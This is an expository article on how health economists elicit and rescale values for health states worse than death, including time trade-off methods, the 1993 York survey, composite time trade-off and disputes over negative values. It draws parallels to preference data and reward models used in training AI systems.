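# Eliciting and bounding preferences about outcomes worse than death for AI training

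## How preferences are measured and how they train AI

A *state worse than dead* is a condition that a person says they would rather die than live in for a stated time. When researchers interview members of the public about severe illness, some of the answers describe such states. Researchers can record only that the person ranks death higher, or they can also ask how far below death the state lies. The second option requires people to compare terrible things with one another, and researchers then have to trust the resulting numbers.

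Health economists and AI developers both collect people's preferences on a large scale. Health economists have done so for more than fifty years, mostly to help public health services decide which treatments to pay for. AI developers ask people to compare answers from language models, the programs behind chatbots, and use the comparisons to train the models. Both fields turn choices into numbers, but only the economists' scale includes a point for death.

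### Death at zero

A preference survey produces at least a ranking. If someone prefers full health to migraine and migraine to death, any three decreasing numbers can represent that ranking, such as 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1. These numbers form an ordinal scale, on which only the order has meaning. On an interval scale, the sizes of the gaps also have meaning, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth as much as a rise from 0.6 to 0.8. Averaging several people's numbers makes little sense without this property, because a gap of 0.2 could be large at one end of the scale and trivial at the other.

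The zero and unit of an interval scale are arbitrary, which is why Celsius and Fahrenheit can both measure temperature. Health economists set them by convention, using two *anchors*, outcomes with fixed values against which they measure other outcomes. They give full health a value of 1 and dead a value of 0, so states worse than dead have values below 0.

Economists call these numbers utilities, or simply values, and they are meant for calculating quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health or its equivalent. Researchers count QALYs by multiplying the time a person spends in a state by the value of that state. For example, *Annexe 3* (2020), part of a British government review of how to value a year of life, counts two years at 0.5 as one QALY. Suppose a patient will live four years at 0.5 without a treatment and five years at 0.8 with it. The totals are 2 and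 4 QALYs, so the treatment gains 2 QALYs.

Dead has to be set at 0 because of this multiplication. A year of being dead adds nothing to the total, and only a year valued at 0 does the same. A year at −0.3 subtracts 0.3, so on this arithmetic a treatment that prolongs life in such a state does harm. That consequence has drawn ethical as well as technical objections. *The QALY is ableist* is subtitled "on the unethical implications of health states worse than dead". The arithmetic also assumes that a year in a given state is worth the same however long the state lasts and whatever came before it. *Annexe 3* cites experiments that contradict both assumptions.

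### Four ways to ask

The easiest method for respondents is the *visual analogue scale*, a line with a label at each end, such as the worst and best health they can imagine. They mark where each state belongs and where being dead belongs. Researchers then divide each state's distance from dead by the distance between dead and the best state. If the best state is at 100, dead at 20 and the state in question at 60, its value is 40/80, or 0.5. States marked below dead get negative values. Respondents don't have to give up imaginary years of life or accept an imaginary risk to mark a state lower, so it is hard to know how much they mean by it.

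In the *standard gamble*, respondents compare living in a health state for certain with taking a treatment that restores full health with probability P and kills with probability 1 − P. The interviewer varies P until the respondent finds the two equally good. *Measuring and Valuing Health Useful Terminology*, a teaching glossary from the University of Sheffield, uses frequent migraine attacks as its example. Full health is valued at 1 and death at 0, so someone who is indifferent when P is 0.8 gives the migraines a value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Of the methods here, this one follows most directly from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, but many people find probabilities hard to work with.

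The *time trade-off* (TTO) varies length of life instead of risk. *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead* (Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya, 2008) traces it to work by George Torrance and colleagues in 1972. The respondent compares ten years in the state with a shorter life in full health, each followed by death. The interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until the respondent has no preference between the two. If six healthy years seem equal to ten years in the state, the state's value is 6/10, or 0.6.

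*Time trade-off* (Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues, 2013) lists 25 features of a time trade-off study that may change the values it produces, some of them apparently trivial. Interviewers who lower the offer one step at a time get values 0.10 to 0.15 higher than interviewers who jump back and forth between high and low offers. The ordinary version of the task also cannot produce a value below zero, because nobody can live for fewer than zero years. Researchers who want negative values have to change the question, usually by making immediate death one of the options or by adding healthy years to both options.

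In a *discrete choice task*, respondents see two health states side by side, such as severe pain without anxiety and extreme anxiety without pain, and pick the better one. They find the task simple, and they never have to reach a point of indifference. Researchers then use a statistical model to infer a score for each state from many such choices. The scores show which states are better and roughly by how much, but unlike time trade-off results, they don't show where death lies on the scale unless researchers add death or length of life to the options. *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, the study behind a value set for England, used both methods and described the output of the choices as a scale of "nonanchored relative values".

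The four methods give different values for the same state. For states that people prefer to death, the standard gamble commonly gives the highest values and the visual analogue scale the lowest, according to *Annexe 3*. *Use of the visual analogue scale for health state valuation*, a review of three decades of studies, reports that the relationship between the methods also changes with the severity of the state. A value such as 0.6 therefore depends on the method used, and there is no independent measurement to check it against.

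### From a questionnaire to a number

Interviewing every patient in this way would be slow, so health services use a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients describe their health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version (3L) has three levels of severity for each dimension, and the newer one (5L) has five. The answers form a five-digit code. In the 5L version, 11111 is the best state and 55555 is the worst, while 21325 means slight problems walking, no problems washing or dressing, moderate problems with usual activities, slight pain or discomfort, and extreme anxiety or depression. There are 243 possible states in the 3L version and 3,125 in the 5L version (Devlin, Roudijk and Ludwig, 2022, *Value Sets for EQ-5D-5L*).

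A *value set* is a table that gives each of these codes one number. Researchers survey the general public to estimate it. Because no survey can cover all 3,125 states, they ask about a selection and estimate the rest with a statistical model. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest British value set, based on interviews with 1,200 adults who each valued ten states from a pool of 102. The interviews used the *composite time trade-off*, which works like the ordinary time trade-off for states better than dead and adds extra healthy years for states worse than dead. The lowest value this method can give is −1.

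The public's values are applied to patients' descriptions of their health, and the resulting numbers affect which medicines people can get. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains that the institute, which advises the National Health Service in England on treatments, divides the extra cost of a new treatment by the extra QALYs it brings. If the patient in the earlier example costs £40,000 more to treat, each of the 2 QALYs costs £20,000. A change in the value set would change the cost per QALY even if nothing about the patient changed.

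### Comparisons as training data

Training from human feedback also relies on people choosing between two things. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people a prompt with two possible answers and asking which is better, and use these to fit a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process made ChatGPT possible. Developers now combine it with other kinds of training, such as rewards for mathematical answers that a program can check, but Lambert still considers it the main method for fitting models to preferences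 that are hard to specify.

People never score most of the answers that the language model produces in that last step. The reward model scores them instead, so any distinction missing from its scores is also missing from this part of the training. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

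To get from choices to scores they need an assumption about how the two are connected, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 would be expected to prefer A. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices people made. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the size of each adjustment as proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the choice made. A pair already at 0.95 therefore changes the model much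 less than a pair at 0.73.

The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, and a reward of −4 does not in itself mean that an outcome is bad. The same is true of scores from the discrete choice task in health economics. Neither scale sets full health at 1 or death at 0, so neither has a point below which an outcome counts as worse than death.

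Under this formula, the size of the gap between two outcomes reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, which may have little to do with how much worse they think the other is. Nearly everyone would choose a stubbed toe over a broken leg, and a headache over a year of torture. Both comparisons push the predicted probability towards 1, so they can't show on their own that the second gap is far larger. A time trade-off or a standard gamble is designed to measure that difference by asking what the respondent would give up.

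Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question the assumption that a single score per outcome can represent what a person prefers. They discuss a general rule in which the chance of a choice rises with the exponential of its expected utility, and one parameter sets how reliable the chooser is, from random to faultless. Bradley–Terry is the two-option case of this rule. People also make mistakes that the rule doesn't describe. They misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Their preferences may also be incomplete. A person may have no answer when asked which of two atrocities is worse, but a reward model will still give both a score.

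Other descriptions of the method also acknowledge weaknesses in its foundations. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences depend only on score differences and that they are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C will very probably prefer A to C). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that both assumptions fail in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the people who provide the data judge under particular instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The method still works well for ordinary requests, but its use for very bad outcomes is more doubtful, because few people have experienced them and the answers are hard to check.

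### Floors, and what people do to answers below them

Different bad outcomes sometimes get the same lowest score. Researchers call this a *floor effect*, and it can arise at three points in a study.

A questionnaire may have a description floor, which is the worst state it can describe. On the EQ-5D-5L this is 55555, the code for the most severe problems on every dimension, so a patient in an even worse condition gets the same code. Rewriting the questionnaire can move the floor. The worst level of mobility is "confined to bed" in the 3L version and "unable to walk about" in the 5L version. AI training data have a description floor too, since people can compare only the answers they are shown.

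The question may not allow a lower answer. The ordinary time trade-off stops at 0, and the composite version stops at −1 because the respondent has only ten extra healthy years to give up. Such floors are normal. Among the 369 articles that Tilling and colleagues reviewed, 333 treated every state as better than dead. This may be partly because more than half of the studies asked people only about their own current health, but it also means that the field mostly did not ask about states worse than dead.

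Finally, the analyst may put a floor on the values after the interviews to keep the average finite. In older versions of the task, a respondent who would not accept any time in a state, however short, implied a value of minus infinity, and one such answer makes the whole sample's average minus infinity. The analyst's floor is the only one of these limits that leaves the fuller answers on file for later researchers.

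Four operations on very low values come up again and again in this literature and in AI. *Truncating* replaces everything below a limit with the limit itself. *Rescaling* squeezes the negative values into a fixed range but keeps their order. *Censoring* treats a recorded value as a limit, "this low or lower", and leaves a statistical model to estimate what lies beyond it; the Tobit model that Rowen and colleagues used for the British value set is a standard tool for this. *Coarsening* gives one label, a *coarse label*, to outcomes that people would rank differently. Here is what each does to four invented values from one person, with the common formula x/(1 − x) for rescaling the negative ones:

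| Original value | Truncated at −1 | Rescaled | Censored at −1 | Coarse label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | not bad |
| −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.25 | bad |
| −1.5 | −1 | −0.6 | −1 or lower | bad |
| −4 | −1 | −0.8 | −1 or lower | bad |

Rescaling keeps all four values distinct and in order, but it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so they no longer form an interval scale. In the original values, the step from −1.5 to −4 is twice the size of the step from −0.25 to −1.5. After rescaling, it is half the size. The QALY calculation nevertheless treats a rise from −0.2 to 0 as equal to a rise from 0 to 0.2. The choice of operation also changes the averages a great deal. If the four numbers were four people's answers about one state, the mean would be −1.29 for the original answers, −0.41 after truncating and −0.25 after rescaling. Devlin and colleagues describe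 the choice between the available transformations as arbitrary, but acknowledge that it can change the results substantially.

Researchers also disagree about where a floor should be. Tilling and colleagues see no obvious reason to stop at −1, since a year of extreme pain might well be as bad as two years of full health are good. They report that Jeff Richardson and Graeme Hawthorne believed nobody can experience a state as bad as −1 and argued for a floor at −0.25. Interviews that stop at a floor can't settle whether some states are worse than it, because they don't record lower values.

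In health economics, a floor is usually a by-product of the method or a way to fix awkward data. An AI developer could also set one on purpose by labelling death and everything worse simply as "bad". The argument for this is that a system whose training never distinguished the very worst outcomes from death would be harder to turn towards them, whether through an error that reversed its goals or through someone else's threat. The objection is that the system would also have no reason to choose death over something far worse, even where people would care enormously which happened.

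## The 1993 British survey and its rescaled negative answers

In 1993 the Measurement and Valuation of Health (MVH) group at the University of York surveyed more than three thousand British adults about EQ-5D health states. Some of their answers implied values as low as −39. The group rescaled the negative answers to between 0 and −1 before averaging them, and its published value set became a model for other countries. *A uniform Time Trade Off method for states better and worse* (Devlin, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2009) reports that NICE recommended using the values in evidence submitted to it and that American and Dutch researchers reused the interview method.

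### Death now, or bad years followed by good ones

Dolan, a former member of the group, describes the survey in *Issues in the Valuation of Health Outcomes* (1997). Interviewers completed 3,395 interviews, at 64% of the eligible addresses. Each respondent got 15 cards, which described 13 health states, full health and immediate death. They ranked the cards, placed them on a visual analogue scale and then valued the 13 states by time trade-off, imagining that each state would last ten years and end in death. The 13 states varied between respondents. The survey covered 43 in all, 42 from the 3L version of the EQ-5D plus unconsciousness. Dolan published the value set in *Modelling valuations for health states* (1997), which estimates all 243 values of the 3L version from the answers about those 42 states.

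The group had chosen its method after a 1992 trial in which 335 people valued six states by standard gamble and by time trade-off, using either a board or a booklet. The board version of the time trade-off gave the most complete answers, and its answers were among the most stable when interviewers returned about ten weeks later. It was also the only version in which the median respondent put 33333, the worst 3L state, below dead, so the method affected which states were rated worse than dead. Dolan suggests that the board, which displayed the ten years, made people think harder about spending so long in such a state.

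In the main survey, the interviewer first asked whether the respondent would rather live ten years in a health state or die immediately. Respondents who chose death then got a different task, on the back of the board. They chose between dying immediately and spending 10 − x years in the state followed by x years in full health. The interviewer varied x until the two options seemed equally good.

George Torrance's earlier version of this task put the healthy years first. Tilling and colleagues explain that the MVH group reversed the order because a respondent might plan to enjoy the healthy years and commit suicide before the bad ones began, and the answer would give no information about the state. The new order also has a drawback, since some people may not believe that anyone could go from such severe illness to full health.

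### Why the answers have no lower limit

Let U be the value of a year in the state. Full health counts as 1 and dead as 0, so a respondent who finds the two options equal is telling the interviewer that

(10 − x) × U + x × 1 = 0

and therefore

U = −x / (10 − x)

Someone who wants four healthy years to make up for six in the state gives it a value of −4/6, or −0.67. Wanting five healthy years for five in the state gives −1, and wanting nine for one gives −9. As x, the number of healthy years, approaches 10, the time in the state approaches zero and the value falls without limit.

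The MVH interviewers moved in steps of a quarter of a year, so the largest x they could record was 9.75, which gives −9.75/0.25 = −39. With whole-year steps the lowest value would have been −9, and with monthly steps −119. The step size on the board therefore set the worst value anyone could express. Equal steps also change the value by very different amounts. Moving x from 0 to 0.25 lowers it by less than 0.03, while moving x from 9.5 to 9.75 lowers it by 20.

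Asking about risk instead of time leads to the same problem. In the standard gamble for a state worse than dead, the respondent chooses between certain death and a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise leaves the patient in the state. The respondent is indifferent when p × 1 + (1 − p) × U = 0, so U = −p/(1 − p). Replacing p with x/10 gives the time trade-off formula. A respondent who would take the treatment only if the chance of full health were at least 97.5% gives the state a value of −39.

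Kind, Gudex and colleagues (1995) deposited the survey data in a public archive as *Health State Valuations from the British General Public, 1993*, so later researchers could calculate the averages without rescaling. In *The episodic random utility model unifies time trade-off and discrete choice approaches*, Craig and Busschbach (2009) found a raw mean of −8.9 for 33333. Taken literally, one year in that state cancels almost nine years of full health. The raw mean for 22222 (some problems on every dimension) was −0.003, which would make being moderately ill no better than being dead. The MVH group's rescaling reduced the number of states with a negative mean from 31 of 42 to 16, and raised the mean for 22222 to 0.50.

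A small share of respondents could produce a gap like that. If one respondent in 75 had valued 22222 at −39, that alone would have lowered the mean from 0.50 to about 0. The American survey had the same problem. According to *Revisiting United States valuation of EQ-5D states*, averaging its raw answers puts 203 of the 243 states below dead.

### Three repairs

Analysts have mainly used three ways to keep negative answers from falling below −1. The simplest is truncation.

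The MVH group rescaled the negative answers with the common formula U/(1 − U), called the monotonic transformation because it keeps them in order. Since U is −x/(10 − x), where x is the number of healthy years the respondent asked for, the denominator 1 − U equals 10/(10 − x), and the formula reduces to −x/10. The lowest possible answer becomes −0.975. The formula has stayed in use by convention, and *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* adopted it for consistency with most earlier studies.

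The linear transformation, which Shaw and colleagues used for the American value set, divides every negative answer by 39. This preserves the answers' relative sizes but leaves nearly all of them just below 0.

Suppose ten people value the same state. One answers −39, one answers −3 and the other eight answer 0.5.

| Respondent | Raw value | Truncated at −1 | Monotonic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
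| Wants 9.75 healthy years | −39 | −1 | −0.975 | −1 |
| Wants 7.5 healthy years | −3 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.08 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean | −3.8 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The raw mean is −3.8, but without the first respondent it would be 0.11. The size of this effect depends on the time steps on the interviewers' board. With whole-year steps, the same person would have stopped at −9 and the mean would be −0.8. With monthly steps, the mean would be −11.8. All three repairs give the state a mean value above dead, where eight of the ten respondents placed it, but they treat the answer of −3 very differently. Truncation makes it equal to the −39, while the linear version puts it close to indifference between the state and death.

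Lamers (2007), in *The transformation of utilities for health states worse than death*, compared the repairs using a Dutch survey in which 298 people had valued 17 EQ-5D states directly. Lamers applied each repair to the negative answers, then estimated a full value set with two common regression models. Truncation gave the largest mean absolute error and the linear transformation the smallest. Models of the median did about as well as models of the mean. Lamers still called the choice between the methods arbitrary. The smaller error is weak evidence for the linear transformation, because dividing the negative answers by 39 also shrinks the differences that the model has to predict.

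The choice of rescaling has large effects on published values. In *Choice of Transformation of Negative Utilities*, Augestad, Rand-Hendriksen and colleagues (2009) applied each country's rescaling to both the raw British and the raw American answers. They calculated the average difference in value across all 29,403 pairs of 3L states. In the published value sets it was 0.345 for Britain and 0.246 for the United States, so a treatment that improved health by the average amount for a year would gain about 40% more QALYs on British values. With the American rescaling, the British figure fell to 0.255, so most of the apparent national difference in attitudes to illness came from the rescaling formula. Their later paper, *Impact of Transformation of Negative Values and Regression Models* (2012), reached the same conclusion about the two value sets.

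### Are the rescaled numbers still utilities?

Patrick and colleagues, who rescaled their own data in 1994, pointed out that the negative numbers then no longer belong to the same scale as the positive ones. This distorts QALY totals. For example, a respondent might think that nine healthy years just make up for one year in some state. The ten years together are then worth the same to that person as immediate death, which is 0 QALYs. The raw value reproduces this, since −9 + 9 = 0. The monotonic transformation changes −9 to −0.9, so the same ten years come to 8.1 QALYs, more than eight years of full health, even though the respondent considered them no better than immediate death.

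Values below −1 aren't necessarily absurd either. Devlin and colleagues compare someone who dies at 50 after a healthy life with someone who is healthy until 52, spends a year in a state valued at −2 and dies at 53. Both lives total 50 QALYs, and a person could reasonably find them equally good.

The usual defence of rescaling is that without a bound, a small number of people determine the average. Dolan gives this statistical reason and adds a psychological one, that respondents may treat the board below dead as a row of equal steps, as they do above dead. A person who moves the slider from 9 to 9.5 healthy years probably thinks of it as adding half a year, and might be surprised that the value drops from −9 to −19. If so, −x/10 may describe what people mean better than the original formula does, although the group had no direct evidence of how respondents understood the steps.

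For the worst states, however, the extreme answers can come from a large minority. In *Negative Utility Scores and Evaluating the AQoL All Worst Health State*, Richardson and Hawthorne (2001) asked Australians about the worst state that another questionnaire, the AQoL, can describe. Of 149 people, 113 considered it worse than dead, and 57 would accept it only if more than eight years out of ten were healthy, which implies a raw value below −4. A bound at −1 would raise the values given by more than a third of that sample.

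Richardson and Hawthorne nevertheless argued for their much tighter floor of −0.25 and rejected Torrance's argument that −1 is a natural limit because it mirrors +1. They wrote that the symmetry amounts at best to a kind of democratic right for each person to subtract as much from the total as another can add. One person's dread of a state could then cancel the whole value of life to someone else, and they doubted that many people would endorse that.

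They had little evidence for their own floor. They asked 116 people to mark dead on a line from the worst to the best imaginable health, and the median mark was at 10 out of 100, which puts the worst imaginable state at −0.11. They then lowered the floor to −0.25 because people tend to avoid the ends of such lines, an adjustment they described as arbitrary. Yet the choice of floor can determine whether a state is rated better or worse than death. In an illustration with their own data, moving the floor from −1 to −0.1 raised the average value of the worst AQoL state from −0.53 to 0.02.

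Craig and Busschbach avoid a floor by changing the way they average. The huge negative values come from dividing by a very short time in the state, which turns a small slip on the board into an enormous difference in value. They instead assume that respondents make errors of similar size in the number of years they give, and fit a single line through everyone's answers. This would give the state a value of 0.47 for the ten invented respondents, and it puts 33333 at −0.30 in the British data. However, the method weights each answer by the square of the years spent in the state, so the people who most want to avoid a state have the least influence on its value. The person who answered −39 accepted a quarter of a year in the state and gets 1/1,600 of the weight of someone who answered 0.5.

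Other researchers changed the question and added a period of healthy "lead time" before the state, which became part of the composite time trade-off.

### Giving everyone the same range

Even with a floor at −1, people have unequal influence. Someone who values the worst state at −1 has a scale two units long, from 1 to −1, while someone who prefers every state to death has a scale of at most one unit. Jakubczyk (2022), in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, attributes this to using death as a common reference point. Setting dead at 0 for each person is a convention and does not show that death is an equally large loss to all of them.

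In Jakubczyk's example, Rachel thinks the worst state is twice as great a loss from full health as death, so she values it at −1. Ross thinks death is twice as great a loss as the worst state, so he values it at 0.5. Their views mirror each other, but the ordinary average is −0.25, which rates the worst state below death, as Rachel does. Jakubczyk instead sets each person's largest possible loss to 1. For Rachel, the worst state then counts as a loss of 1 and death as 0.5, and for Ross the reverse is true. Both outcomes have an average loss of 0.75, so the worst state is as bad as death and has a value of 0.

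The method needs no floor. If the state in the ten-person example is the worst one the ten people considered, the method gives it a value of 0.27 using the original answers, including the −39. It also gives people more equal influence. If Rachel comes to see the worst state as a 10% greater loss, the ordinary average falls by 0.1, but if Ross makes the same change, it falls by only 0.025. With equal ranges, either change lowers the result by about 0.03.

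Jakubczyk tested the idea on Polish data. In a 2016 survey, 1,252 people valued 5L states by composite time trade-off, and 63% considered 55555 worse than dead. Giving everyone the same range raised the value of that state from about −0.42 to −0.25. In a model that treated answers of −1 as "−1 or lower", it rose from −0.45 to −0.11, and the share of all states valued below dead fell from 4% to 0.1%. An older Polish survey of 321 people, which used the 3L version, showed a similar rise from about −0.54 to −0.36, although its negative answers had already been rescaled in the usual way. Using these higher values would favour treatments that prolong life over treatments that improve it.

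Equal ranges rest on a moral assumption too, that the largest loss is equally important for everyone, when some people may really have more to lose. The results also depend on the questionnaire. Adding a worse state scales down all the other losses of the people who dread that state most. Jakubczyk accepts that the choice between such rules is normative, but shows that some rules fail a basic test. An unpublished proposal by Schneider, van Hout and Brazier gives everyone the same range between full health and the worst state, and places death on that scale only after averaging. Under that rule, a state that everyone prefers to death can come out worse than dead.

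Anyone who pools annotators' ratings of harm faces the same choice. Suppose annotators rate how bad it would be if someone followed a chatbot's advice, on a scale with no lower end. In a plain average, one very low rating can outweigh all the others. Cutting ratings off at the level of death prevents this, but it also treats outcomes that some annotators consider far worse than death as equal to death. Rescaling each annotator's ratings to the same range evens out their influence, provided that they all rated similar material. If one annotator saw only rude replies and another saw instructions for torture, the rudest reply would get the same score as the worst torture instructions.

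Pairwise comparisons keep one extreme rating from dominating the pooled result, because each choice counts once, but they don't record how strongly the annotator felt. A developer who collects ratings can keep the originals alongside the pooled scores, as the York group did, so that others can pool them again under a different rule.

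## The composite time trade-off and whether negative answers carry information

The 1993 interviewers recorded values as low as −39 because their task shortened the time in the bad state whenever a respondent asked for more healthy years. In 2006 Robinson and Spencer described a task that keeps the time in the bad state fixed and adds extra healthy years to the start of both options. Respondents who have nothing left to give up in the ordinary task can then give up some of these extra years, which researchers call *lead time*. The EuroQol Group, the research network that developed the EQ-5D, used lead time in the composite time trade-off, now the standard task for valuing the 5L version. The task gives no values below −1, so researchers don't have to rescale its negative values. But these values hardly fall as the states get worse, and since 2019 researchers have argued about whether they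 mean anything.

### Ten extra healthy years

*Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) describes an interview that starts with the ordinary task, in which Life A is ten healthy years and Life B is ten years in the state. Some respondents give up all ten healthy years, which means they would rather die now than live Life B. For them, Life B becomes ten years in full health followed by ten years in the state, and Life A becomes T healthy years. T starts at ten, and the interviewer varies it until the two lives seem equally good to the respondent.

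If v is the value of the state, indifference means that

T × 1 = 10 × 1 + 10 × v

and therefore

v = (T − 10) / 10

A respondent who finds seven healthy years as good as the twenty-year life has given up three healthy years to avoid ten bad ones, so v is −0.3. At T = 2, v is −0.8. The interviewer moves in half-year steps, and each step changes the value by 0.05 anywhere on the scale. On the 1993 board, the last step lowered the value by 20.

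When T reaches 0, Life A is immediate death, v is −1 and the task ends. A respondent who finds immediate death and the twenty-year life exactly equal scores −1, and so does one who feels that even fifty healthy years would not make up for the ten bad ones.

The formula assumes that ten bad years are equally bad whether or not ten good ones come first. It also assumes that respondents accept the whole of Life B. With the healthy years first, they can plan to die before the illness begins, which the York group's order prevented. In a trial of lead time reported in *A comparison of alternative variants of the lead and lag time TTO* (Devlin, Buckingham and colleagues, 2010), 40% of participants agreed that with a very bad state they had thought they could choose the longer life and then die when the state began. Anyone who actually answers on that basis is comparing T healthy years with ten healthy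 years, and will never give a value below 0.

### People who use up every year they are offered

The trial involved 207 members of the British public, who each valued five 3L states with two of four versions of the task. Three versions put the healthy years before the bad state, in different proportions. The fourth put them after it. The results for 33333, the worst 3L state, show how much depends on the amount of lead time:

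| Healthy years, then years in the state | Lowest possible value | Share who used up all the healthy years | Mean without these people | Mean including follow-up answers | Mean if people who never reached indifference count as −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, then 10 | −2 | 21% | −0.70 | −1.00 | −10.58 |
| 10, then 5 | −2 | 18% | −0.68 | −1.18 | −6.34 |
| 5, then 1 | −5 | 20% | −1.77 | −3.92 | −7.92 |

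About a fifth of the participants ran out of healthy years to trade in each version, even though the last one allows values down to −5. Allowing lower values made negative answers more negative but hardly reduced the number of people who reached the limit. Devlin and colleagues call this a framing effect. They add that it was not a pure test, because the version with the lowest limit also had the shortest time in the state.

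Participants who ran out got follow-up questions that offered more healthy years or a shorter time in the bad state, and most then reached a point of indifference. Under 5% of participants, according to the paper's summary, did not reach one under any variant (for 33333 the share was 3–5% with the healthy years first and 10% with them last). Devlin and colleagues suggest two explanations. These people may be making a different kind of judgement, that this is "a very poor health state indeed", which no exchange of years can measure. Or they may have talked themselves into refusing every offer out of bravado, in which case their refusals would be weak evidence of their real preferences. The last column of the table assigns them an arbitrary value of −100, so these few people determine the average, as the answers of −39 did in the York data.

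As a check on the minus sign, participants in the trial also said, after valuing 33333, whether they considered it better than being dead, worse, or the same. Of the 139 people with a negative value, 97 said worse, 34 said the same and 8 said better. The 68 people with a positive value were much less consistent, as 43 of them also said worse. In this trial, a negative value was therefore fairly good evidence that the person ranked the state below death, but a positive value was poor evidence that they ranked it above.

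Two larger studies of lead time followed, one with about 400 people in each of four countries and one with 6,222 people online. According to Janssen and colleagues, many respondents gave up every available year even for states that were clearly not severe. Many also rushed, with a median time per task of 37 seconds in the four-country study and 17 seconds in the online study. Large clusters of answers were at exactly 0, which would make many states as bad as being dead.

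The EuroQol Group therefore kept the ordinary task for states better than dead and used lead time only for states worse than dead. In the first test, with 121 people in Rotterdam, the median task took 68 seconds, and 98% found the instructions clear, although 60% found it hard to decide exactly where the two lives were equal. Nobody gave a negative value to the mild state 12112 or the moderate state 33133, so the composite version had removed the implausible answers about mild illness. For 53555, the most severe state tested, the cluster of answers at 0 shrank and a new one appeared at −1. But everyone now had to choose death over a state before they could give it a negative value, and this choice later became the main suspected cause in the dispute over negative answers.

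### Do worse states get lower values?

A simple test of a negative scale is whether worse states get lower values on it. Researchers measure the severity of an EQ-5D-5L state by adding up its five digits and subtracting five, so 11111 has severity 0, 21325 has 8 and 55555 has 20. This measure weights all five dimensions equally, but values on a working scale should still fall roughly as severity rises.

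Gandhi, Rand and Luo (2019), in *Valuation of Health States Considered to Be Worse Than Death*, ran this test on composite time trade-off data from Singapore, the Netherlands, China, Thailand and Canada, analysing positive and negative values separately. Among the 1,000 respondents in Singapore, the mean positive value fell from 0.89 for the mildest states to 0.21 for the most severe, and the correlation between value and severity was −0.614. For the negative values, which made up about a third of the answers, the correlation was practically zero (−0.016). The mean negative value even rose slightly with severity, from −0.98 to −0.89. The other four countries gave similar results, and Gandhi and colleagues concluded that lead time discriminates poorly between states worse than dead.

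Means so close to −1 suggest that the floor was part of the problem. Someone who has already given −1 to a state of severity 12 can't give 55555 a lower value. The slight rise needs a different explanation, because a floor can only flatten a downward trend.

Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, attributed this lack to the choice of data. People differ in how severe a state has to be before they prefer death, so the negative answers at each level of severity come from different people. In the invented example below, based on an illustration in their paper, four respondents each value four states.

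| Respondent | Severity 5 | Severity 10 | Severity 15 | Severity 20 | Slope of the person's own line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.060 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.090 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.054 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.060 |
| Mean of the negative answers | none | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

All four people give worse states lower values every time, yet the mean of the negative answers stays at −0.4. At severity 10, only B is below zero. At severity 15, B has dropped to −0.7, but D has just fallen below zero, to −0.1, which brings the mean back up. At severity 20, A and C also fall just below zero and bring the mean back up again. An analyst who looked only at the negative answers would conclude that these people can't distinguish more severe states from less severe ones.

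Statisticians have known about this kind of selection bias for decades. Roudijk and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Hausman and Wise on samples cut off by the quantity being studied. They also show that the bias can arise at cutoffs other than 0, the value assigned to being dead. When they split their data at 0.8, the values above 0.8 no longer fell with severity, although nobody has suggested that answers about mild illness are meaningless.

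### A pattern that survives shuffling

To avoid the bias, Roudijk and colleagues fitted a separate line to the ten answers of each of the 983 respondents in the Dutch valuation study. They then grouped the respondents by how many of the ten states they had valued below zero. They reasoned that people with more negative answers should have flatter lines if those answers were noise, and steeper lines if people simply differed in their thresholds. The lines were steeper. In a second analysis, they fitted separate slopes to each person's positive and negative answers. The average slope was −0.028 per point of severity for positive values and −0.041 for negative ones. On these figures, people distinguish more sharply between states they consider worse than death than between states they consider better than death.

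Jakubczyk (2023), in *Re-revisiting the Utilities of Health States Worse than Dead*, tested this reasoning on data from the Polish valuation study, in which 1,510 respondents each valued ten states. Jakubczyk randomly reshuffled the negative values to remove any relation to severity and repeated the threshold analysis, but the results did not change.

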